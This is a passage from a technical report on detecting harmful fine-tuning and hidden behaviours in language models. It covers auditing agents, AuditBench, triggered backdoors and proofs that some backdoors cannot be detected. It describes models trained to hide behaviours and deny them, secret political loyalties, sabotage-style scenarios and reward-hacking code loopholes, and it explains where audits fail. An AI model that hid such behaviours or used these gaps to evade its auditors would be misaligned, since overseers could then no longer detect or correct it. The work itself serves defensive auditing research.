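The agent audited each model 20 times with each set of tools, which gives 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones per set. The table shows the percentage of harmful-model audits that scored above the threshold, for thresholds set at different false alarm rates.

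| Tools | No false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal benchmark | 0.6 | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| Model queries | 0.0 | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| Training data | 18.1 | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| Data and queries | 5.6 | 20.3 | 40.4 |
| Data, queries and benchmark | 1.9 | 35.6 | 58.8 |
| Data, queries and altered benchmark | 45.3 | 47.7 | 57.6 |
| Data, queries and summary | 41.9 | 43.7 | 51.1 |
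| Data, queries, altered benchmark and summary | 0.0 | 4.2 | 59.5 |
| All of these plus Python | 6.2 | 56.2 | 60.1 |

With all its tools, the agent caught 56.2% of audits of harmful fine-tunes at a 1% false positive rate, nearly three times as many as with the refusal benchmark alone.

### Why the data helps

An agent that can only question the fine-tuned model and its parent has to guess what to ask, and it did barely better than chance. An agent that sees the training data can use it to choose prompts. In one audit, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 10% of the HEx-PHI requests under an ordinary system prompt. When the agent copied a system prompt from the training data, the rate rose to 84%, while the parent stayed at 0% with the same prompt. An ordinary refusal test would have measured only the 10% rate, which harmless fine-tuning can also cause.

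An agent that reads only a few training examples can miss the harmful ones. One harmful dataset had 10 harmful examples among 1,000, so an agent that views 20 random lines has only about an 18% chance of seeing at least one (1 − 0.99²⁰). Audits with the data and query tools lasted about 24 turns in total. Egler and colleagues found that the summary tool, which covers every line, let the agent catch the model trained on this dataset.

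The model that the agent detected least often was the one trained on another model's output, because the training data contains nothing that looks harmful. In one audit, 4.3% of this model's answers on HEx-PHI were harmful, compared with 5.3% for its parent model, and the agent gave the fine-tuned model a score of 6.

### Why more tools did not always help

Letting the agent query the model as well as read the training data lowered detection at a 1% false positive rate from 23.1% to 20.3%. An agent that searches harder also finds more faults in harmless models. By disguising the request, the agent got the model trained on Alpaca, one of the assistant datasets, to list ways to destroy property. The parent model recognized the disguised request and refused. Training on Alpaca does weaken refusals, as Fraser and colleagues found with two open models, so the agent was partly right about the model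 even though the customer had done nothing wrong.

Some of the differences in the table are probably noise. At a 1% false positive rate, adding Python appears to raise detection from 4.2% to 56.2%, but at 5% the two sets of tools are almost tied. The scores are whole numbers, so there are few thresholds to choose from. With Python, a threshold of 9 gave exactly one false alarm in 100 harmless audits. Without it, more than one harmless audit presumably scored 9 or higher, which ruled that threshold out. One or two audits can therefore determine a figure in the 1% column.

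One false alarm in 100 audits is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 5%. The 100 audits also cover only five harmless datasets, so they are weak evidence of how the agent would treat the variety of data that real customers upload.

Combining audits made the verdicts more consistent. In a second experiment, ten agents separately audited each model using only the data and query tools, and another agent read their reports, investigated further and gave the final score. This caught 49.4% of harmful models with no false alarms, compared with 5.6% for a single agent with the same tools. A single audit cost about $1, so ten cost about 8% of the $120 that Egler and colleagues paid on average for a fine-tune.

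With the data and query tools, OpenAI's o3 caught 16.6% at a 1% false positive rate, compared with 20.3% for Claude Sonnet 4. Both models date from 2025, so a current model would probably do better. Egler and colleagues warn that a skilled attacker could design data to mislead the agent, although their own attempts to distract it failed.

### What the audit instructions leave out

The 56.2% figure applies only to the kinds of harm in the test. Egler and colleagues included a harmful model only after confirming that it gave harmful answers to HEx-PHI requests, with altered prompts if necessary. This criterion would have excluded a model trained only to hold a false belief, such as that cakes bake at 450°F.

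The instructions have the same focus. The agent must base its score on frontier labs' safety policies, including whether the model refuses harmful requests, whether its harmful answers are specific enough to do damage, whether it answers harmless requests harmfully, and whether the misbehaviour spreads across domains. The table compares the test and these four questions with the five objectives.

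| Objective | Harmful models in the test | Closest question in the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale refusal removal | Five, mostly conditional | Whether the model refuses |
| Single-category unlocking | None | Whether misbehaviour spreads |
| Implanted belief | None | Whether harmless requests get harmful answers |
| Ideological slant | None | The same, if the agent considers slant harmful |
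| Vulnerable code | Two, which also misbehave more broadly | Whether harmless requests get harmful answers |

The scoring scale reserves 9 and 10 for severe failures, such as misbehaviour across several domains, and assigns a 5 or 6 to "potential for misuse in limited scenarios". An agent that found a narrow harm, such as a single unlocked hazard category, and followed the scale would therefore give a score well below the threshold of 9.

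In one audit of the insecure-code model, the agent compared code from the fine-tuned model and its parent. It reported that the parent wrote secure code in every scenario tested, while the fine-tuned model consistently wrote code with flaws such as cross-site scripting. The agent described the problem accurately but gave the model an 8, so the model would have passed at the threshold of 9. Other audits of the same model reached 9.

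An agent with the training data might notice a false belief, but only if it knows the claim is false. The study's only evidence on this is discouraging, because the agent often gave high scores to the harmless model trained on proteins and disease, thinking the dataset taught false medical information. It would also have trouble recognizing false reports about events after its own training cutoff.

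Slant would be even harder to detect, because Graham and colleagues' economics answers look reasonable one by one, and the model that summarises the dataset has instructions to report only examples that could override safety guardrails and to ignore minor issues. The provider could easily add questions about facts, politics and code to the instructions, but would then have to measure the false alarms again, because many legitimate datasets contain disputed claims, opinions or imperfect code.

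### Finding a hidden political loyalty

Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, compare reading the training data with questioning the model as ways to audit for a political objective. They trained Qwen models of three sizes to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only with certain users. The models did this in about 70% of the conversations meant to elicit it and almost never in others.

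Five fixed questioning techniques revealed nothing unless the auditor knew which politician to ask about, even if the auditor knew what kind of user triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the name, direct questions revealed the loyalty in 10% to 17% of answers from the three models.

When told everything, Petri, an automated auditing agent, got the smallest trained model to show the behaviour in 40% of 20 audits, but it also got loyal-looking answers from the same model without the training in 70%. An auditor that steers hard towards a suspected behaviour can produce it in a harmless model, so the model without the training needs the same audit for comparison.

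Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how concerning 100 random conversations from each training set were, and the model picked out harmful examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data. As the share of ordinary data rose, more of the examples it rated most concerning were false alarms. At 3%, a sample of 100 has about a 4% chance of containing no harmful examples, but a provider could avoid this by rating the whole dataset.

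The result probably doesn't apply to ideological slant in general, because these training examples openly encourage extreme acts, so a reader can recognise each one on its own.

### AuditBench

Someone who downloads a model usually has to audit it without the training data, and AuditBench measures how well an agent can do that. Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours. They implanted each behaviour using either example conversations or synthetic documents describing it, then trained the models in one of two ways not to admit it, which gave 56 models. The second step was necessary because models trained on documents had at first confessed on about half of the test prompts, according to the team's announcement.

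The investigating agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, can always set the model's system prompt and talk to the model. It is told that there is a behaviour to find and makes ten guesses, and a run succeeds if any guess is right. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times per model with each of 13 sets of tools. The table gives success rates over all 56 models.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
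|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| The model continues raw text, with prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| The model writes the user's messages, with prompts from a helper model | 53.2% |
| The auditor supplies the first words of the answer, with prompts from a helper model | 51.6% |
| The same three techniques without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri | 30.9% |
| Changing the activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

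These figures are not comparable with the 56.2% for the fine-tuning auditor. Every AuditBench model has something to find, so the test does not measure false alarms, and allowing ten guesses is generous.

The helper model mattered because the agent used the techniques poorly on its own. In two-thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation, the agent never tried it. With a helper that writes 20 or 100 varied prompts at once, the agent doesn't need to keep trying. Sheshadri and colleagues call the general problem a tool-to-agent gap, meaning that a tool can produce good evidence that the agent then ignores or misreads. One agent received summaries that plainly described a model becoming increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation, but concluded that the model was flattering the user.

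The helper's advantage mostly disappeared on the hardest models, which had learned from example conversations and received the stronger training against confessing. On these models, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points.

One success shows why the missing data matters. A model had learned to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and ordinary chat rarely revealed this. When the agent had the model write the user's messages, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then posed as such users and identified the behaviour in 14 of 16 runs. In effect, the model reproduced enough of its training data to reveal which users to try.

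### Which objectives AuditBench covers

AuditBench covers different objectives from those in the fine-tuning auditor's test. None of AuditBench's 14 behaviours involves refusing less, either in general or in one hazard category. Many are faults in how the model converses, such as flattery, self-promotion and defending the dignity of inanimate objects.

Two models have a political lean. One subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and the other is sceptical of specific laws on AI. For a version of the second model trained on documents, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat, 15 with the helper writing prompts, and 14 with a tool that describes activations in words. An agent can therefore detect a political lean on one subject without training data, at least in the easier models, but it will probably miss the lean if it only chats with the model.

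Two more behaviours involve code. One model writes programs that pass only the listed tests and presents them as complete solutions, and another leaves loopholes in the code that scores an AI system during training. Neither is a security flaw of the kind that lets an outsider break into a website. The behaviour closest to an implanted belief is inventing citations about AI safety, but a model that does this makes things up rather than repeating a fixed false claim.

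For beliefs, the closest thing to an audit is a four-turn interview that Slocum and colleagues tried. The interviewing model did not know the topic, but the researchers had told the model under test that it had recently learned some new information, true or false. An ordinary audit would not have that advantage.

Petri has the same limit as the fine-tuning auditor's instructions. Its 106 default scenarios mostly offer a model chances to commit serious sabotage. When the agent read Petri's summaries, its success on a model that cares strongly about animal welfare fell from 60 of 64 runs to 37, because it spent its time on problems from the summaries. On a model that defers to users even when they are wrong, the summaries raised the agent's success from 17 runs to 41.

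### Newer audits without the training data

Several newer tools have reportedly done better on AuditBench, usually with a restriction. With the self-reporting add-on from *Introspection Adapters*, the agent succeeded on 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next best tool and 44% for the best tool that uses a model's internals. That test used the original AuditBench models, some of which Sheshadri and colleagues later retrained after finding an error in the data, so the 59% isn't strictly comparable with the 58.0% in the table.

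The same add-on was also tested on nine models trained to comply with disguised harmful requests. Without seeing any training data, and again with several guesses allowed, it identified the behaviour in 57.8% of attempts. It succeeded at least once on seven of the nine models. It gave false reports especially often on the unmodified parent model.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) improves the way a model's activations are pushed towards honesty. Its method raised the agent's success from about 43% to between 83% and 91%, but only on models trained on documents, which are the easier half. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* used a partial training method to separate seven AuditBench models from their parent. However, its researchers chose those seven because they clearly showed their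 behaviour, and did not compare the method with others in a realistic audit.

*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) searches more systematically for planted behaviors like the poems that mention 1997. It compares the fine-tuned model's next-word probabilities with its parent's on 141 tasks and picks the three where they differ most. It then looks for words that appear in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers on a task and in none of the parent's.

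The method identified the right task for 56 of 108 altered Llama models, including 45 of the 53 in which the habit was firmly established. It flagged only one of 30 clean models. The list of tasks had to be narrowed first, because searching all 141 flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. When the researchers removed the affected task from the list, the method classified 100 of the 108 altered models as clean.

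A search for repeated words might find a false oven temperature, because the same number would recur across recipes. It would probably miss most slanted answers and insecure code, because their wording varies.

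## The test coverage each objective would need

So far each kind of check has come with its own success rate, and those rates don't say how much testing a given objective takes. A common scale makes the objectives easier to compare. Let p be the chance that a prompt drawn at random from some pool gets an answer that shows the harmful change. If a checker sends n such prompts, the chance that at least one of them shows it is

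1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

A 95% chance of at least one hit takes about 3/p prompts, where p is the chance that a single prompt produces a hit. That is exactly 299 prompts when p is 1% and 2,995 when p is 0.1%. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses the same model for triggers and adds that the first hit takes 1/p prompts on average, which is 100 and 1,000 prompts in these two cases.

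The choice of pool matters more than n. It helps to split p into two factors:

p = t × h

In the next table, t is the share of prompts in the pool that touch the affected subject, and h is the chance that the model shows the change when given such a prompt. The numbers are illustrative. The value of h is 0.9 throughout, and t is taken from the make-up of HEx-PHI, CWEval and Anthropic's political test where possible. For the false belief, t is one in 100,000, a guess at how often an obscure subject, such as the dose of a rarely used drug, comes up in ordinary traffic.

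| Change | Pool of prompts | Share on the affected subject | Random prompts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| All refusals removed | Harmful requests | All | 2 |
| One hazard category unlocked | Harmful requests | 1 in 11 | 36 |
| One kind of security flaw | Coding tasks | 1 in 31 | 102 |
| Slant on one issue | Political questions | 1 in 150 | 498 |
| One false belief | Ordinary questions | 1 in 100,000 | about 333,000 |

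In every row, two prompts on the affected subject would be enough (1 − 0.1² = 99%). A checker who has no idea which drug is affected would need a third of a million. For beliefs, a good guess about the subject therefore helps far more than a large number of prompts, so most of the effort goes into searching for the unknown claim.

The formula also assumes that the checker can recognise an affected answer by reading it. That is reasonable for a phishing email, but a wrong dose looks just like a right one, a single one-sided answer proves very little, and the parent model might have written the same insecure program.

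### Rare answers from ordinary models

Even a harmful answer to a harmful request doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the model. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five unmodified models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but when it answered each request 10,000 times with normal randomness, 74.0% got at least one harmful answer. For OLMo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

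A rule that flags any model that ever complies would therefore flag nearly every parent too, given enough tries. The checker has to compare rates, and rates this low are expensive to estimate by repetition. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They push a copy of the model towards harmful answers, draw k answers x from the copy, and weight each one by how likely the original model was to write it:

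estimated rate = (1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · P_original(xᵢ) / P_copy(xᵢ)

Here h(xᵢ) is 1 if a judge model calls the answer harmful and 0 otherwise. The method took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, and about 500 were enough to estimate a rate near one in 10,000. It requires the weights, so a provider or someone who has downloaded the model can use it, but a customer who can only send questions to a hosted model can't. Each estimate also applies to only one wording of a request, and innocent rewordings sometimes changed the rate by several orders of magnitude.

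Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict what will happen with many more requests than they test. For each test request they estimate the probability q that one answer shows the bad behaviour, and convert it to a score:

ψ = −log(−log q)

Among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests scoring above a threshold ψ falls nearly linearly as ψ rises. A line fitted to the ten highest scores can therefore be extended to estimate the risk from requests too rare to turn up in the test. When this method used 900 requests to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

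The method assumes that test requests and real requests come from the same source, that users don't adapt to the model, and that the fitted line stays straight beyond the range of the test. The last assumption is plausible for harmful requests, which come in many variations with gradually rising odds of success. It would probably fail for a false belief about cakes, because questions about cakes are unlike the other questions, and the ten highest scores on other subjects contain no information about them.

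### Telling a rise from a normal rate

Vulnerable code needs a different calculation, because unmodified models write it as well. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the parent's working programs are insecure and 30% of the fine-tuned model's are. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a difference δ between two models. For two rates r₁ and r₂ measured on separate sets of tasks, it reduces to

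n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [r₁(1 − r₁) + r₂(1 − r₂)] / δ²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size δ. This gives n = 7.85 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 tasks per model. A common variant of the formula that pools the two rates gives 293. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would take about 1,090 tasks per model.

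Giving both models the same tasks reduces the number of tasks needed. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, about 147 tasks would be enough. Closely related tasks raise the number again. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the naive one, so a test like that needs about nine times as many questions for the same precision. A checker who writes ten variants of each of 30 coding tasks therefore has the equivalent of between 30 and 300 independent tasks, possibly much closer to 30.

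An inaccurate scorer increases the number of tasks needed even further. With the error rates implied by Firouzi and Ghafari's figures, Semgrep would report 36% for the parent and 38% for the fine-tuned model instead of 20% and 30%. Detecting that smaller gap would take about 6,900 tasks per model. Running real attacks on 290 programs is a better use of resources than running a static analyser on thousands.

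The same formula works for ideological slant, with the variance of the shift across questions replacing the bracketed term. If the shift in lean score has a standard deviation of 0.3 across questions, detecting an average shift of 0.20, about what right-leaning economics data produced in GPT-4.1, would take about 18 questions. Detecting a shift of 0.05 would take about 280. None of these numbers accounts for variation between training runs.

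### The five objectives side by side

| Objective | Refusal test | General benchmark | Test that would show it | Does it need a guess about the topic? | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wholesale refusal removal | Large rise in compliance | Often no change | The refusal test itself | No | Outputs; the parent's too if it refused little |
| Single-category unlocking | Small rise overall, large rise in one category if the list includes it | Probably no change | Compliance scored by category, about 30 requests each | Yes, the category | Outputs of the model and its parent or a control |
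| Implanted belief | Usually no change | No measurable change from one fact | Direct and indirect questions, checked against an outside source | Yes, the subject | Outputs; training data or the parent's activations to find the subject |
| Ideological slant | Not measured | Usually no change | Neutral open questions and forced choices, scored by topic | Not for a broad lean; yes for a single issue | Outputs of the model, its parent and a balanced control |
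| Vulnerable code | Not measured | No change if it tests only whether code works | Attacks on working programs | Partly, the kind of flaw | Outputs of the model and its parent; a safe place to run code |

A modest number of prompts would meet these needs for every objective except beliefs. Suppose a checker can run 10,000 prompts per model. Thirty requests in each of SORRY-Bench's 44 categories take 1,320 prompts, 290 coding tasks take one each, and Anthropic's 1,350 political pairs take 2,700. That leaves about 5,700 prompts, enough to test 1,900 facts in three wordings each. Those facts could cover a good part of one reference book, so the checker should choose the book based on the customer's declared purpose.

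### Ten harmful jobs in ten thousand

A provider also has to live with the false alarms. Suppose it receives 10,000 fine-tuning jobs and 10 of them are harmful, the same assumed rate as in the TruthfulQA example. The best set-up that Egler and colleagues tested, described in the section on auditing agents, caught 56.2% of harmful fine-tunes at a 1% false positive rate. On these jobs it would flag

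harmful: 10 × 0.562 ≈ 5.6

harmless: 9,990 × 0.01 ≈ 99.9

That makes about 106 flagged jobs, of which about 6 are harmful and 100 belong to customers who did nothing wrong. Ten thousand jobs is not an unusual load. In April 2024, OpenAI's *Introducing improvements to the fine-tuning API and expanding our custom models program* reported that customers had trained hundreds of thousands of models since the previous August, an average of 10,000 in less than two weeks.

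Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, argued that the false alarm rate, not the detection rate, limits how useful an intrusion detector can be. The same holds here. If the auditor caught all ten harmful jobs but still had a 1% false alarm rate, only 9% of its flags would be correct. If it kept its 56.2% detection rate but cut false alarms to 0.1%, 36% of its flags would be correct.

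But to show with 95% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 0.1%, a provider would have to audit 2,995 harmless models without a single false alarm. This number comes from the formula at the start of this section, with harmless models in place of prompts.

Testing for more objectives adds false alarms, as OpenAI's 13 separate categories do. Five tests, each with a 1% false alarm rate and independent errors, would flag about 490 harmless jobs in this example. The provider could lower each test's false alarm rate to about 0.2%, but it would then miss more harmful models. Or it could run the extra tests only on jobs flagged in the first round. Sending 3,000 extra prompts to both the fine-tuned model and its parent would mean collecting and scoring 60 million answers for all 10,000 jobs, compared with 636,000 for the 106 flagged jobs.

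### Triggers

A trigger can combine with any of the five objectives. It adds a third factor to the formula:

p = t × h × g

where g is the share of test prompts that contain the trigger. Two random harmful requests are enough to expose a model that has lost all its refusals. If the same model complied only after a trigger found in one prompt in a million, the number would be about 3.3 million. So the easiest objective to see becomes harder to see than the false belief in the first table.

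Hughes and colleagues measured how large the contrast is. The table gives the range across six models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, with the most effective set-up for each.

| Planted behaviour | Rate without the trigger | Rate with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful requests | 0–45% | 22–82% |
| Labels harmful prompts as safe | 0–14% | 15–100% |
| Writes negatively about anything | 1–3% | 5–85% |
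| Writes negatively about one person | 0–3% | 55–100% |

The first row is mildly encouraging for a checker because two of the six models complied with 23% and 45% of harmful requests even without the trigger, which an ordinary refusal test would detect. In the last row, the trigger is the person under discussion, so the model will appear normal unless the checker thinks to ask about that person, in which case a few questions will reveal the slant.

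A checker can also look for the trigger itself. Hughes and colleagues inserted about 24,000 candidate strings into test prompts and ranked them by how often each brought out the behaviour. The real trigger came first in 14 of 28 cases and in the top three in 17, but the researchers had put it on the list, which an outside checker could do only by luck. Unrelated strings can also score high. In one model with weakened refusals, half of them got harmful answers at least 53% of the time. A list of likely subjects may still catch a trigger that isn't on it, because some models trained to react to one American politician also reacted to the names of others.

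### What the proofs assume

How far could better questions take a checker who has only a model's answers? Srivastava compares a safe model with an unsafe one that answers identically except when a trigger is present. Let ε be the share of test prompts with the trigger, δ the share of real prompts with it, and L the extra harm per triggered prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. After m random test prompts, any estimate of the harm in real use has an average error, for at least one of the two models, of at least

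(δL / 4) × (1 − ε)ᵐ

For example, if a trigger appears in one in 100,000 test prompts but in a tenth of real prompts, and L = 1, the error after 3,000 test prompts is still at least 2.4 percentage points. The true harm in this case is 0 for one model and 10 points for the other.

Choosing each question based on earlier answers doesn't help in Srivastava's worst case, because the triggers are scattered at random and no prompt is more suspicious than another. Real triggers tend to be meaningful subjects or phrases, so a clever questioner can presumably do better. The proof also assumes that the unsafe model never behaves unsafely without its trigger, but the models in the table above often did.

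If a probe on the model's activations detects the triggered state, the number of samples needed depends on the probe's quality rather than on how rare the trigger is in the test. That quality is γ = 1 − a − b, where a and b are the probe's false alarm and miss rates. The same factor shrank the measured differences for refusal scorers and static analysers. With γ = 0.8, Srivastava's formula gives about 62,000 samples to estimate the harm within 5 points with 95% confidence. The samples have to include prompts from real use, so the method suits monitoring after release better than checking before it.

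Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger result using cryptography in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. They show that whoever builds a classifier, such as a model that approves or rejects loans, can give it a hidden trigger that no efficient tester can find by submitting inputs and checking the outputs. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, and most of modern cryptography relies on the same assumption. They also prove that some triggers stay hidden from a tester who has the complete weights, but that proof covers only simple networks built on random features and assumes that certain lattice or graph problems are hard to solve.

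Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) extend the idea to language models in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*. They assume that the developer scrambles every model before release with a cryptographic technique called indistinguishability obfuscation, and that a method exists for hiding messages in ordinary text. They call their constructions purely theoretical.

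In the last two works, whoever hides the trigger also controls how the model is built. A fine-tuning customer doesn't have that control, so neither proof covers what a customer could hide in a dataset. The proofs are much closer to the situation of someone who downloads a finished model from a stranger. The known constructions are far from a working language model, but no number of questions could rule out a trigger hidden this way.
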